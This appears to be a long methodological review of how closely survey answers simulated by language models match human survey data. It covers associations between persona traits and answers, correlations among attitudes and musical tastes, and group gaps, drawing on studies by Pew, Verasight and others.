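No published comparison appears to report Cramér's V between party and answers to a climate question for both people and simulated respondents. None of the eleven items that Argyle and colleagues compared was about climate. Bang and colleagues asked about climate policy, but their figures for party combine all issues. Suchecki and Florès used European climate questions, but their personas did not include party.

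Kim and colleagues' data would allow the calculation, since every persona included a party affiliation. They analysed ideology instead because party and ideology overlap, with a Cramér's V of 0.41 among the respondents.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate for ideology. Based on the group differences in the table and the size of each group, differences between ideological groups account for about 17% of the total variance among people and at least 28% in the simulation. For a yes-or-no question, those shares would correspond to a V of about 0.42 among people and at least 0.53 in the simulation. The simulation therefore exaggerates the association, but the increase is far smaller than the hypothetical one from 0.40 to 0.90.

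The estimate averages over 20 questions and six models that erred in different directions, and unlike V, it holds other traits constant. It can indicate the likely size of the error in place of the missing figure, but not how strongly the models link party itself to a particular climate question. Chen and colleagues made the nearest direct comparison of V, for political views and other subjects, where small simulated samples inflated the difference.

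### Climate misinformation and personal networks

People's climate opinions also depend on whom they talk to. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested whether simulated respondents reflect this. In one of their three surveys, conducted in 2025, 377 Americans said whether they agreed with each of three misleading claims and whether they were likely to share it. One claim was that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity.

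The personas included three groups of traits:

- demographic facts, such as age, education and income
- attitudes and behaviour, including political leaning, how carefully the person thinks about complex issues, and their use of news and social media
- personal networks, such as how many people they discuss climate change with and how close they are to them

The team tried three versions of the persona in 13 set-ups, which combined models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast with different ways of asking for an answer. For each version, they averaged the answers from all 13 set-ups and fitted a regression to predict the average from the traits.

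| Climate claims | People | Simulations (three persona versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in belief that the traits explain | 10% | 72–76% |
| Variation in sharing that the traits explain | 21% | 73–75% |
| Correlation between belief and sharing | 0.42 | 0.95–0.96 |

Averaging probably accounts for much of these differences, because each simulated answer is an average over 13 set-ups, while each human answer comes from one person. Suppose the traits explain 20% of the variation in a single set-up's answers and the other 80% is noise that differs from one set-up to the next. Averaging 13 set-ups divides the variance of the noise by 13, which raises the explained share to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 / 13), or 76%. In the same way, averaging could raise a correlation of 0.42 between belief and sharing to about 0.90.

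Real set-ups are unlikely to differ only by random noise, so some exaggeration probably remains. Estimating its size would require running the same regressions separately for each set-up.

The relative weight of the traits is better evidence, because averaging away noise raises the share explained by each group of traits by the same factor. When Choi and colleagues removed the network traits from the regression, it lost a substantial part of its predictive power for people but little or none for the simulations. Attitudes and behaviour accounted for most of the predictive power in the simulated data. Political leaning and trust in science likewise appeared most often in the models' written reasoning across the three surveys, and networks appeared much less.

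One possible explanation for the climate survey is that the example persona states a contact's relationship to the respondent, such as family member, and how close the two are, but not what the contact thinks about politics or the climate. A model has no obvious way to tell whether having a close relative as a contact makes someone more or less likely to believe the claim. Among people, the same facts are informative because they correlate with things the survey did not record.

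The averaged simulations ranked people by belief almost as well as the traits allow. Their correlation with the real answers was 0.29, while a regression on the traits that explains 10% of the variation would reach about 0.32. For sharing, the simulations reached only 0.12 to 0.17, compared with about 0.45 for the regression. The models seem to have treated sharing as a consequence of belief. Among participants, 40% to 59% believed each claim but only 20% to 24% would have shared it, and people's reasons for sharing evidently differ from their reasons for believing.

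### Real divides and invented ones

A study of South Korean labour policy shows most clearly how an exaggerated link differs from an invented one. *Ideology and Policy Preferences in Synthetic Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of 2,000 South Koreans with 3,500 respondents simulated by GPT-4o. The personas specified age, gender, education and ideology. One of the ten questions asked whether recent minimum wage increases had reduced employment, and another asked whether the country needs a later retirement age because its population is ageing.

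| Share saying yes | Wage question: people | Wage question: GPT-4o | Retirement question: people | Retirement question: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 45% | 0% | 79% | 100% |
| Somewhat liberal | 48% | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| Moderate | 62% | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| Somewhat conservative | 75% | 100% | 73% | 8% |
| Very conservative | 88% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Cramér's V, calculated from the shares | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

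The V values in the last row use the real sizes of the ideological groups for both samples. South Koreans divide by ideology on the minimum wage, and GPT-4o exaggerated the divide. They hardly divide on retirement, where the human V of 0.06 is barely above the value of about 0.04 that chance alone would produce, so the divide GPT-4o simulated on that question is spurious.

Lee, Park and colleagues conclude that the model overemphasises ideology on politically charged topics and does so less severely on others. Their percentages don't really support the second claim. Among the questions they class as less divisive, V rose by 0.55 on the minimum wage, by 0.70 on retirement, and from 0.10 to 0.54 on whether to make dismissals easier. GPT-4o seems to have applied a general left–right pattern to labour policy, whether or not South Koreans follow it. The researchers suspect that assumptions from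 American politics played a part.

In the paper's statistical tests of how similar the two samples are, the answers of somewhat conservative respondents on retirement came out as adequately similar. That is impossible with shares of 73% and 8%, so at least one of the two results must contain an error. If the researchers had only swapped the two answer options for the simulated data, V would still be 0.76.

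A journalist who had only the simulated data could not tell the exaggerated divide from the invented one, since V is 0.76 in both.

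## Whether attitudes and tastes hang together as they do among people

Most of the comparisons so far link a trait in the persona to a single answer. Sociologists and psychologists often want to know which answers go together, for example, whether people who like blues also like jazz, or whether people who accept divorce also accept abortion. A simulation can match the average strength of these associations and still get most of the individual ones wrong.

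### Seventeen kinds of music

The 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts asked 9,249 Americans whether they liked to listen to each of 17 genres of music. Ma and colleagues had three models answer the same questions using a persona for each respondent. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times per persona, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, which gave the 554,940 simulated respondents mentioned earlier. The models answered all 17 questions in one reply, so each answer could depend on the ones before it.

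Seventeen genres form 136 pairs, and the team calculated V for each. The average V was similar among people (0.264) and in the simulations (0.247), but the two sets of V values correlated at only 0.06 across the pairs. The paper gives a p-value below 0.01 for this correlation, which can't be right, because a correlation of 0.06 across 136 pairs has a p-value of about 0.5. There is therefore no detectable relationship between the human pattern and the simulated one.

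| Liking both genres | V, people | V, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Electronic and hip-hop | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Electronic and gospel | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Folk and bluegrass | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Blues and bluegrass | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In the published matrices, the simulated V differs from the human V by 0.15 on average, more than half the size of a typical human V. The average simulated V matches the average human V only because the errors cancel out. Ma and colleagues classed eight genres as popular because songs from them had appeared on the American singles chart. The simulated V was 0.04 too high on average for pairs of popular genres, 0.10 too low for pairs of other genres, and about right for mixed pairs.

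V has no sign, so the table also doesn't show the direction of the links, though the overall shares sometimes determine it. Among GPT-4.1's simulated respondents, 18% like hip-hop and 71% like bluegrass. If all the hip-hop fans also liked bluegrass, V would be 0.30, the highest value a positive link could reach with these shares. It is 0.64, so the link must be negative, and simulated hip-hop fans tend not to like bluegrass. The same calculation gives a negative link for the other two models. Among people, liking hip-hop is almost unrelated to liking bluegrass.

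Practically every bluegrass fan among GPT-4.1's simulated respondents also likes country. Cramér's V between liking the two genres is 0.85, about the highest value possible given how many respondents like each.

Some of the links are missing because the simulated respondents like too many genres of music, between 40% and 46% of them depending on the model, compared with 24% for people. At least 95% of the simulated respondents like classic rock, compared with half of the real ones, which leaves little variation that could be linked to other answers. Given the shares of GPT-4.1's respondents who like blues and classic rock, a positive link between the two could not exceed a V of 0.34, which is below the 0.40 found among people. This doesn't explain every missing link, because DeepSeek R1's shares would have allowed a V of up to 0.79 for the same pair, and its V was 0.02.

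Combining several models would not remove these errors, because the models share many of them. For alternative rock and gospel, V is 0.07 among people but between 0.52 and 0.69 in all three models. The models disagree widely on other pairs. For jazz and Broadway musicals, V is 0.48 with GPT-4.1 and 0.02 with Claude, compared with 0.40 among people.

### Who likes what

Ma and colleagues also examined how taste depends on social position. For each genre, they used a regression to estimate how liking it varies with age, income, gender and race, holding constant the other three traits as well as education and urban residence. The estimates for gender and race are differences in the share of people who like the genre.

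| Difference in percentage points | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway, women minus men | +11 | +56 |
| Pop, women minus men | +8 | +41 |
| Country, women minus men | +5 | +1 |
| Folk, women minus men | 0 | +9 |
| Bluegrass, white minus other | +12 | +50 |
| Reggae, white minus other | −4 | −40 |
| Gospel, white minus other | −13 | −6 |
| Electronic, white minus other | +2 | −14 |
| Pop, white minus other | +8 | −17 |

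The simulations exaggerate the gender gap in liking Broadway musicals about fivefold and nearly erase the gap for country music, which women like slightly more than men. They show a gender gap for folk and a racial gap for electronic music that don't exist among people, and they reverse the racial gap for pop. They do worst overall on race, with gaps of 40 points or more for six genres, while the largest racial gap among people is 20 points, for country.

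These gaps help explain the strange links between genres. If white personas usually like bluegrass and rarely like hip-hop, while other personas do the opposite, the two tastes will be negatively associated even if nothing else connects them.

With the other traits held constant, income is linked with liking classical music, jazz, blues and opera among simulated respondents, but has no detectable link with liking any of them among people. The regression uses the logarithm of income. If that is the natural logarithm, a doubling of income goes with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of simulated respondents who like classical music, compared with less than half a point among people. Ma and colleagues describe this as a return to the mid-twentieth-century hierarchy of highbrow and lowbrow taste. But their regression also holds education constant, and they don't report the coefficients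 for education, so the income results can't show whether people's tastes still differ by class through education.

For 12 of the 17 genres, the simulations shifted the link between age and taste significantly towards younger listeners. For alternative rock, the age coefficient went from −0.03 among people to −0.53. The regression also includes the square of age, so the change in this coefficient doesn't by itself measure the change in the gap between young and old. Older people like classic rock more than younger people do, but the simulated coefficient was less than half the human one, which is expected when nearly every persona likes the genre. The age coefficients for country and bluegrass were close to the human ones.

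Ma and colleagues suggest that internet text often contains the claims that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but contains little about how real people's tastes combine. Models would then learn the stereotypes but not the combinations. If so, simulations should do better on politics, where people explain their views in writing, than on habits such as listening to music. The study covers only music, so it can't test this.

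### Morals and immigration in Singapore

Attitudes should then be easier to simulate than tastes. Lam and colleagues tested attitude questions with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and respondents from the World Values Survey in Singapore. Eight of their 27 questions were statements about the effects of immigration, with the options "disagree", "hard to say" and "agree". The other 19 asked how justifiable various acts are, from divorce to terrorism, on a scale from 1 to 10. The personas listed 14 traits, including religion, ethnicity and the language spoken at home.

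The team compared two ways of giving the model the questionnaire. In slow sampling, which most researchers use, the model receives the persona and answers one question or a small block of questions. It then starts afresh with the next block. In fast sampling, it receives the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. With 30 runs per persona, fast sampling took 50 hours instead of 335 and cost about $300 instead of $600.

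In both modes, the answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation that averaged less than a quarter of the human one. On six moral questions, including theft and bribery, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. They also all agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. V is undefined when an answer never varies, so the team left out these seven questions. This removed 100 of the 199 possible pairs, including every link that the simulations had lost entirely because the answers never varied.

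| V between pairs of questions | Immigration, slow | Immigration, fast | Morals, slow | Morals, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 21 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 78 of 171 | 78 of 171 |
| Correlation with the human V values | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Mean signed difference from the human V | −0.17 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

These correlations are much higher than the 0.06 for music, though the studies also differ in model and country. The signed differences suggest that GPT-5.4 understates links on immigration and slightly overstates them on morals. A few questions with almost no variation distort both averages.

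On immigration, nearly all simulated respondents agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, so V was close to zero for most pairs that included this statement. Without these pairs, the average V for fast sampling is 0.45, almost the same as the human 0.47. But as with music, the simulation gets the pattern of links wrong, and individual V values are off by 0.21 on average. For example, V for views on cultural diversity and crime is 0.49 among people and 0.84 in the simulation, while V for views on asylum and crime drops from 0.40 to 0.16.

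On moral questions, the near-constant answers about political violence obscure part of the exaggeration. Without that question, the simulated V is too high by about 0.11 with slow sampling and 0.06 with fast sampling. The excess is largest for questions about sex, life and death. For example, the V between attitudes to abortion and euthanasia is 0.30 among people, 0.67 with slow sampling and 0.56 with fast sampling. But the simulations understate the link between attitudes to dodging fares and evading taxes, which has a V of 0.45 among people, 0.13 with slow sampling and 0.27 with fast sampling.

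Some of the figures for people may be too high. The scales start at 0 or 1, but the paper's summary statistics give a minimum of −2 for every question. The World Values Survey uses negative numbers for missing answers, so Lam and colleagues may have counted "no answer" as an option. Someone who skips one question often skips others too, which would inflate the links between people's answers but not between those of simulated respondents, who answer everything. This would make GPT-5.4 seem to understate links more than it does.

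Fast sampling came closer to the human V values on both measures and both subjects. Lam and colleagues conclude that researchers who choose to simulate respondents do not need the slow method. Fast sampling was not closer in every case, however. The V between attitudes to casual sex and to sex before marriage is 0.40 among people, 0.57 with slow sampling and 0.88 with fast sampling.

The comparison also doesn't show what happens when each question is asked in a separate conversation. In the example slow prompt that Lam and colleagues published, all eight immigration statements appear in one block, so the model answered them together in both modes.

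### Comparing maps of opinion

A simulated survey can reproduce the right V for two questions and still get the structure of the whole set of answers wrong. Lam and colleagues checked for this with the maps mentioned earlier, which come from multiple correspondence analysis. Each answer option, such as "divorce is never justifiable", is a point on the map, and options that the same people tend to choose lie close together. The team kept the two dimensions that capture the most variation and drew separate maps for real and simulated respondents.

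The position, size and rotation of such a map are arbitrary, so two maps can show the same structure and look different. Procrustes analysis shifts, turns, flips and resizes one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. The remaining mismatch, M², runs from 0 for maps with the same shape to 1 for maps with nothing in common. Tucker's coefficient of congruence compares the fitted maps one dimension at a time. It is 1 if the points have the same relative positions and 0 if their positions are unrelated. Statisticians usually require at least 0.85 to call two dimensions fairly similar.

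| Fit with the human map | Immigration, slow | Immigration, fast | Morals, slow | Morals, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (M²) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Congruence, first dimension | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Congruence, second dimension | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Even the best simulated map leaves nearly half of the human map's spread unmatched. When the team resampled the human data, M² was at most 0.0004. This benchmark is too strict, because the team seems to have pooled 30 resamples, which averages out most of the sampling error. But even a single resample would probably have an M² of only about 0.01.

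The simulations did better on morals than on immigration when Lam and colleagues compared V values, but worse when they compared maps. This is probably because the V comparison omits questions with no variation, while the maps keep them. In the maps, 11 of the 19 moral questions had only one answer category left. That is more than in the V comparison, apparently because the maps merge answer options. A question that all simulated respondents answer alike sits at the centre of the map, so it can't match the spread-out human points. M² is therefore affected by both lost variation and wrong links, and can't be used to tell them apart.

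### How tightly opinions are tied together

Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how closely a person's opinions are related. Constraint can come from an ideology, from living among people with similar views, or from logic. For example, someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous has a reason to avoid them.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared constraint in 28 language models and the 2024 General Social Survey. Barrie and Cerina used 52 attitude questions and personas made up of demographic traits. They estimated the polychoric correlation between every pair of questions, which gave 1,326 correlations for each model, and summarised these with two measures.

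The first principal component is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much as possible of the variation between respondents. If opinions mostly follow a left–right line, it will be close to a left–right score. Its share of the total variation measures how far a single dimension can summarise people's opinions. When all pairs of k questions have the same positive correlation r, the share is

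share of first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.10 between every pair gives a share of 12%, and a correlation of 0.40 gives 41%.

Effective dependence measures how far the answers can be predicted from one another along any number of dimensions. It uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, a number that is 1 when no two questions are correlated and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the others. The usual definition is

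effective dependence = 1 − determinant^(1 / (k − 1))

For two questions, this is r². With more questions, the two measures can differ greatly, as two invented sets of four questions show.

| Correlations among four questions | Share of first component | Effective dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 between every pair | 45% | 0.11 |
| 0.80 within two pairs, 0 between the pairs | 45% | 0.49 |

In the second row, opinions are strongly connected but vary along two separate dimensions, so a single score summarises them no better than in the first row. High values on both measures would mean that opinions are strongly connected and vary mostly along one dimension.

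Barrie and Cerina found substantially higher constraint in the simulations than among people. They allowed for uncertainty in the human figures by resampling the survey and filling in missing answers several times. They also measured how much of the simulated variation lies along each dimension found among people, and found that the simulations put too much weight on the leading dimension and lacked much of the secondary structure. For example, if people differed mainly in left–right position and, independently, in how much they trust institutions, such a simulation would exaggerate the left–right differences and lose much of the variation in trust.

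This agrees with the correlations that Bang and colleagues found on unrelated issues, which were 1.6 to 4.6 times too strong, and with Suchecki and Florès's European data, in which 15 questions behaved like about five. Psychological questionnaires show the same tendency. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares language models with people on four of them. The first component accounts for a median of 49% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 28% for all 263 human participants. For a subset of 100 people, the human figure is 33%, which is the fairer comparison because this measure, like V, rises in small samples. The typical correlation between two questions is 0.36 for the models and 0.25 for those 100 people. In their audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise found that scales meant to measure different things collapsed into one direction.

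Many survey respondents pay little attention to politics. If language models resembled well-informed people with carefully considered opinions, their answers might be more strongly correlated than those of survey respondents, but about as strongly correlated as those of experts. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared seven models with 277 professional philosophers and found that the simulated answers to different questions were still too strongly correlated. This was partly because the models gave specialists in the same field nearly the same views, although such specialists often disagree.

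### Holding the persona constant

Barrie and Cerina then held the persona's traits constant to see how much of the constraint remained. This calculation removes the part of each correlation that the traits can account for. With one trait z, the formula for what is left of the correlation between answers x and y is

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²) )

In the invented survey, worry about the climate and support for a fuel tax each correlate with party at 0.40 among people and 0.90 in the simulation. If the two answers correlate with each other at 0.35 among people, the correlation with party held constant is (0.35 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.23, because values, experiences and friends also connect these people's opinions. In the simulation, party is the only connection, so the two answers correlate at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, and holding party constant reduces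 the correlation to zero.

Barrie and Cerina found that holding demographic traits constant lowered constraint (how closely attitudes are linked) far more for language models than for people. Demographics therefore accounted for a larger share of the links in the simulated responses.

This contrast alone does not prove that the models stereotype people. When a model answers each question in a separate conversation, the answers have only the persona in common, so removing the persona's influence must remove nearly all of the constraint, even in a simulation that gives each trait exactly the right weight. But such a simulation would have too little constraint overall, as Bang and colleagues' random draws from the human party shares did. Stereotyping is the better explanation because the models have too much constraint before the traits are held constant, and that constraint depends heavily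 on the traits.

### Predicting a link and acting it out

A model might be able to predict how attitudes are related and still fail to reproduce those relationships in a simulated survey. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested GPT-4o's ability to predict them. They first asked 376 Americans how strongly they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of subjects. Attitudes on some distant subjects were closely linked. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

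GPT-4o then received a person's answer to one statement, with no demographic information, and had to predict the same person's answer to another. Ma and Powell did this for every pair of statements and each of the five possible answers, using 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they correlated the five given answers with the five predictions. Across all pairs, the correlation between these values and the human correlations was 0.77.

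GPT-4o was doing more than matching statements that sound alike. Ma and Powell measured how similar the statements in each pair were in meaning, and when they repeated the comparison with only dissimilar pairs, the correlation fell to 0.72. They also report that GPT-4o tended to overrate links that were weaker among people than the wording would suggest, and to underrate links that were stronger. They interpret this as a bias towards similar wording, but the evidence is weak because any imperfect predictor will tend to overrate links picked out for being unusually weak.

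GPT-4o also predicted individuals' answers fairly well. Given a participant's answers to eight statements similar to the target statement, it predicted the exact answer 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a statistical model trained on the human answers and 29% for chance. With eight dissimilar statements, GPT-4o was right 42% of the time and the statistical model 46%. In both cases, GPT-4o's improvement over chance was a little more than three quarters of the statistical model's.

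GPT-4o's correlations were far more extreme than people's. The human ones lay between −0.65 and 0.76, mostly near the middle, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o overestimates the strength of associations. Their method can't really show this, because it uses just one prediction for each given answer. Suppose GPT-4o treats two statements as almost unrelated, predicting "neither agree nor disagree" on the second for four of the five possible answers to the first, and "agree" only when the person strongly agrees with the first. The correlation is still 0.71. In a real sample, people who give the same answer to the first statement differ widely on the second, which keeps correlations low, but a single prediction per answer leaves out that variation.

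The correlation of 0.77 is better evidence about direction than about strength. If the human correlations are normally distributed around zero, predicting 1 for every positive link and −1 for every negative one would score about 0.80. The 0.77 also can't be compared directly with the 0.06 for musical tastes or the 0.28 to 0.69 in Singapore, because those figures compare V values, which have no direction and so don't measure whether a model correctly predicts which opinions oppose each other.

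Other research suggests that models can also estimate how strongly answers are associated when they aren't playing respondents. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text alone*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) used language models to predict how strongly questionnaire items correlate, without using any answers to them. Peer reviewers approved their plan before the results were known.

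A model can estimate a correlation with one number per pair of questions, but a simulated survey has to reproduce it through thousands of separate answers, with the right number of people who break the pattern. If GPT-4o's best guess replaced each person's answer about guns in Ma and Powell's sample, nearly everyone who wants action on climate change would also think that more guns are bad for society. The correlation could then be close to 1 instead of 0.58, even though the model had predicted its direction correctly. Missing exceptions can't explain the errors on music, however, because the simulations also got wrong which tastes go together. To find out whether those errors come from missing knowledge or from a failure to use it in simulated answers, a researcher could ask the same models to estimate the 136 correlations directly.

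## Tests by a polling organisation and across many surveys

Most of the comparisons so far cover one or two questionnaires on a few subjects. Someone who wants to replace a poll with a simulation needs to know how the simulation performs on many subjects and for every group the poll reports on. Two studies from late 2026 address this. One is by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the other compares three models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada.

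### Pew's digital twins

Pew tested whether simulated data can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. It used "digital twins", simulated respondents modelled on particular people, and compared the results from different AI models. The test included questions about current topics and also examined the twins' factual knowledge and the certainty of their answers.

Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, conclude that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

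A simulation can hardly make both of these errors on the same question, because if 97% of a sample gives the same answer, two groups that each make up half the sample can differ by at most 6 percentage points. Pew's twins therefore probably exaggerated the gaps between groups on some questions and answered others so uniformly that groups could barely differ, as happens when a program favours the most likely answer.

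The larger errors for Republicans also affect the link between party and opinion. Suppose a simulation is off by 12 points for Republicans and by 5 points for Democrats. The gap between the parties is then off by 7 points if both errors go in the same direction, and by 17 if they go in opposite directions. So a simulation that is less accurate for one party than for the other must get the gap wrong, though the sizes of the errors don't show whether the gap is too wide or too narrow.

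The errors on Republicans would fit the earlier conjecture that models describe Republicans as Democrats imagine them, but Pew's result doesn't test it.

### Group percentages and V

Polls usually publish the percentage of each group that gives an answer. For a yes-or-no question and two groups, anyone can convert these percentages into Cramér's V:

V = gap × √( w(1 − w) / (p(1 − p)) )

Here the gap is the difference between the two groups' shares saying yes, w is the proportion of the sample in one of the groups, and p is the share of the whole sample saying yes. When w and p are both 0.5, as in the invented survey, the square root is 1.

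The formula also shows that V is not very sensitive to errors about small groups. Suppose a question splits the sample evenly and a simulation is wrong by 15 points about a group that makes up 12% of the sample. V then changes by at most about 0.10. For a group that makes up 3%, it changes by at most about 0.05. A simulation can badly misrepresent a minority and still have an acceptable V for race, so researchers should also report the error for each group.

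A single gap can also mislead readers about which trait caused the error. Suppose 80% of Black personas and 40% of white personas are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and race makes no difference within either party. If members of each party worried about the climate at the human rates in the invented survey, 62% of Black and 46% of white respondents would worry, a gap of 16 points. At the simulated rates, the gap would be 36 points. The model would seem to exaggerate racial differences, although it had used only party.

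The percentages also don't show whether an error comes from the model's probabilities or from the way the program turned them into answers. If 95% of simulated Democrats worry, the model may have given that answer a probability of 95%, or it may have given it a probability of 68% and been run at a temperature of 0.25. Since a table of opinions by group covers one answer at a time, it can't show whether answers to different questions are related.

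### The quality of the human sample

Pew Research Center interviews only real people in its own polls, so it has an interest in how simulations perform. It also has good human data to compare them with. Pew recruits its panel by probability sampling, selecting people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. It points out that someone could use AI accounts to answer opt-in surveys for money on a large scale, whereas each member of its panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average.

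Careless or automated answers add random error to the human data, which weakens the measured associations. If 10% of the respondents in the invented survey answered at random, V would fall from 0.40 to 0.36. That drop is too small to explain the large exaggerations reported earlier, but it could matter in studies where the simulated and human values are close.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

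The survey company Verasight, which sells human surveys and so has a similar stake, has published several tests. The first, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found that the overall shares were off by an average of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error for demographic groups was 8 points.

A later test, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, asked whether people approved of Donald Trump, which party they would vote for, and a new question about housing and zoning. The simulated share approving of Trump was off by about 4 points, only slightly more than expected from a second human survey. But the error averaged about 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents and reached 30 points in some small groups. Some of the largest errors may be due to chance, since a group of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points.

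The model also flipped the answers of about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump. If half of the sample disapproved, this alone would move the overall result by 10 points. Other errors must have offset much of that shift, so the overall figure was good partly because mistakes cancelled out.

The overall results were worse for questions that pollsters seldom ask. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 adults. They found that the simulation could approximate answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 adults and a matched simulated sample. The simulation did not replicate the human response patterns on either political or non-political questions.

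Models may do better on familiar questions because their training data includes published polls. A model trained on many reports of Trump's approval rating by party can give plausible shares for each party without simulating how anyone forms an opinion. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's related argument that a match with published results cannot show whether a model simulated respondents or estimated the population directly. The loneliness study therefore compares both approaches with European probability surveys, and evaluates the gap between age groups as well as each group's average.

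Researchers can rule out memory of the results by making their predictions before the survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this for 22 questions and registered its hypotheses in advance. The predicted and actual averages had a rank correlation of 0.71, and the median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the largest errors were on questions about how often residents walk and where they would like to live in three years.

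The study also tested whether the simulation could predict which questions would divide groups and in which direction. It succeeded for three of the four ways of dividing the sample. But it missed a real gap between city and county residents and produced a gap between Black and white residents that the survey did not find. The successes are better evidence than a match with published polls, but they don't show that the gaps were the right size.

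### Ten surveys and seven topics

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on questions from ten high-quality surveys covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Ratto gave the models personas and compared their answers with those of real groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

The benchmark assigned the survey's average answer to every group, as if the groups did not differ. The models' answers for the groups were less accurate than this benchmark.

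A simulation can do worse than the average for several reasons, so this result doesn't prove that the models fail to capture any group differences. The table illustrates this with the invented survey.

| Share worried about climate change | Democrats | Republicans | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | – |
| Survey average for both parties | 50% | 50% | 20 points |
| Simulation with half the real gap | 60% | 40% | 10 points |
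| Simulation that exaggerates the gap | 95% | 5% | 25 points |
| Simulation with the right gap but too much worry | 95% | 55% | 25 points |

The last simulation matches the gap between the parties exactly but loses because it overestimates everyone's worry. The one above it loses because it more than doubles the gap, although it gets the overall share and the direction of the gap right.

A formula separates these errors. Let b be the error in the overall share, h the standard deviation of the human group shares, s that of the simulated group shares, and r the correlation between the two sets of shares. For groups of equal size,

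mean squared error of the simulation = b² + s² + h² − 2rsh

The mean squared error of the survey average is h². If the simulation gets the overall share right, its error is smaller than this only when s is less than 2r times h. With a perfect pattern (r = 1), the simulation can exaggerate the differences almost twofold and still be more accurate than the survey average, but with r = 0.5, any exaggeration makes it less accurate.

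The survey average also has an unfair advantage, because it comes from the human answers that a simulation is supposed to replace. If groups typically differ from the average by 5 points, a model that is off by 8 points for everyone will be less accurate than the average, even if it reproduces the differences between groups perfectly. Errors in the overall shares were often this large in Morris's test. Ratto's comparison is therefore good evidence that a published average predicts a group's answer better than these models do, but weak evidence about how well the models reproduce associations.

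Ratto also found that the models narrowed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, a problem Chen and colleagues had found with much smaller simulated samples.

Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This agrees with Pew's and Verasight's results for Black adults. Ratto warns of harm if organisations use such simulations to design policy or to give advice about health and employment. On some questions the models erased real group differences in access to services, so a health service that relied on such a simulation could underestimate how much access to care varies.

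### Flattening and caricature

Researchers disagree about whether language models flatten social groups or caricature them, partly because "flattening" has two meanings. It can mean that members of one group give answers that are too similar, which usually makes associations stronger, or that different groups give answers that are too similar to each other, which makes associations weaker. Kim and colleagues' simulated climate opinions varied too little but followed the persona too closely, so they could be described as either flattened or caricatured.

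Researchers also disagree about whether simulated respondents flatten or exaggerate the gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues report "the opposite" of flattening, but they limit this claim to attitudes linked to identity, and their small samples inflate the measures. Bang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of exaggeration because they compared samples of equal size. The table shows their results as ratios to the human results, where 1 is a perfect match.

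| Simulated ÷ human | Qwen, three surveys | Gemma, three surveys | GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between parties | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread within parties | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For two separate human samples, the ratio for the party gap was between 0.98 and 1.09, so chance does not explain the models' exaggeration. Qwen and Gemma widened the party gap by similar amounts, but Gemma lost much more of the disagreement within parties in every survey.

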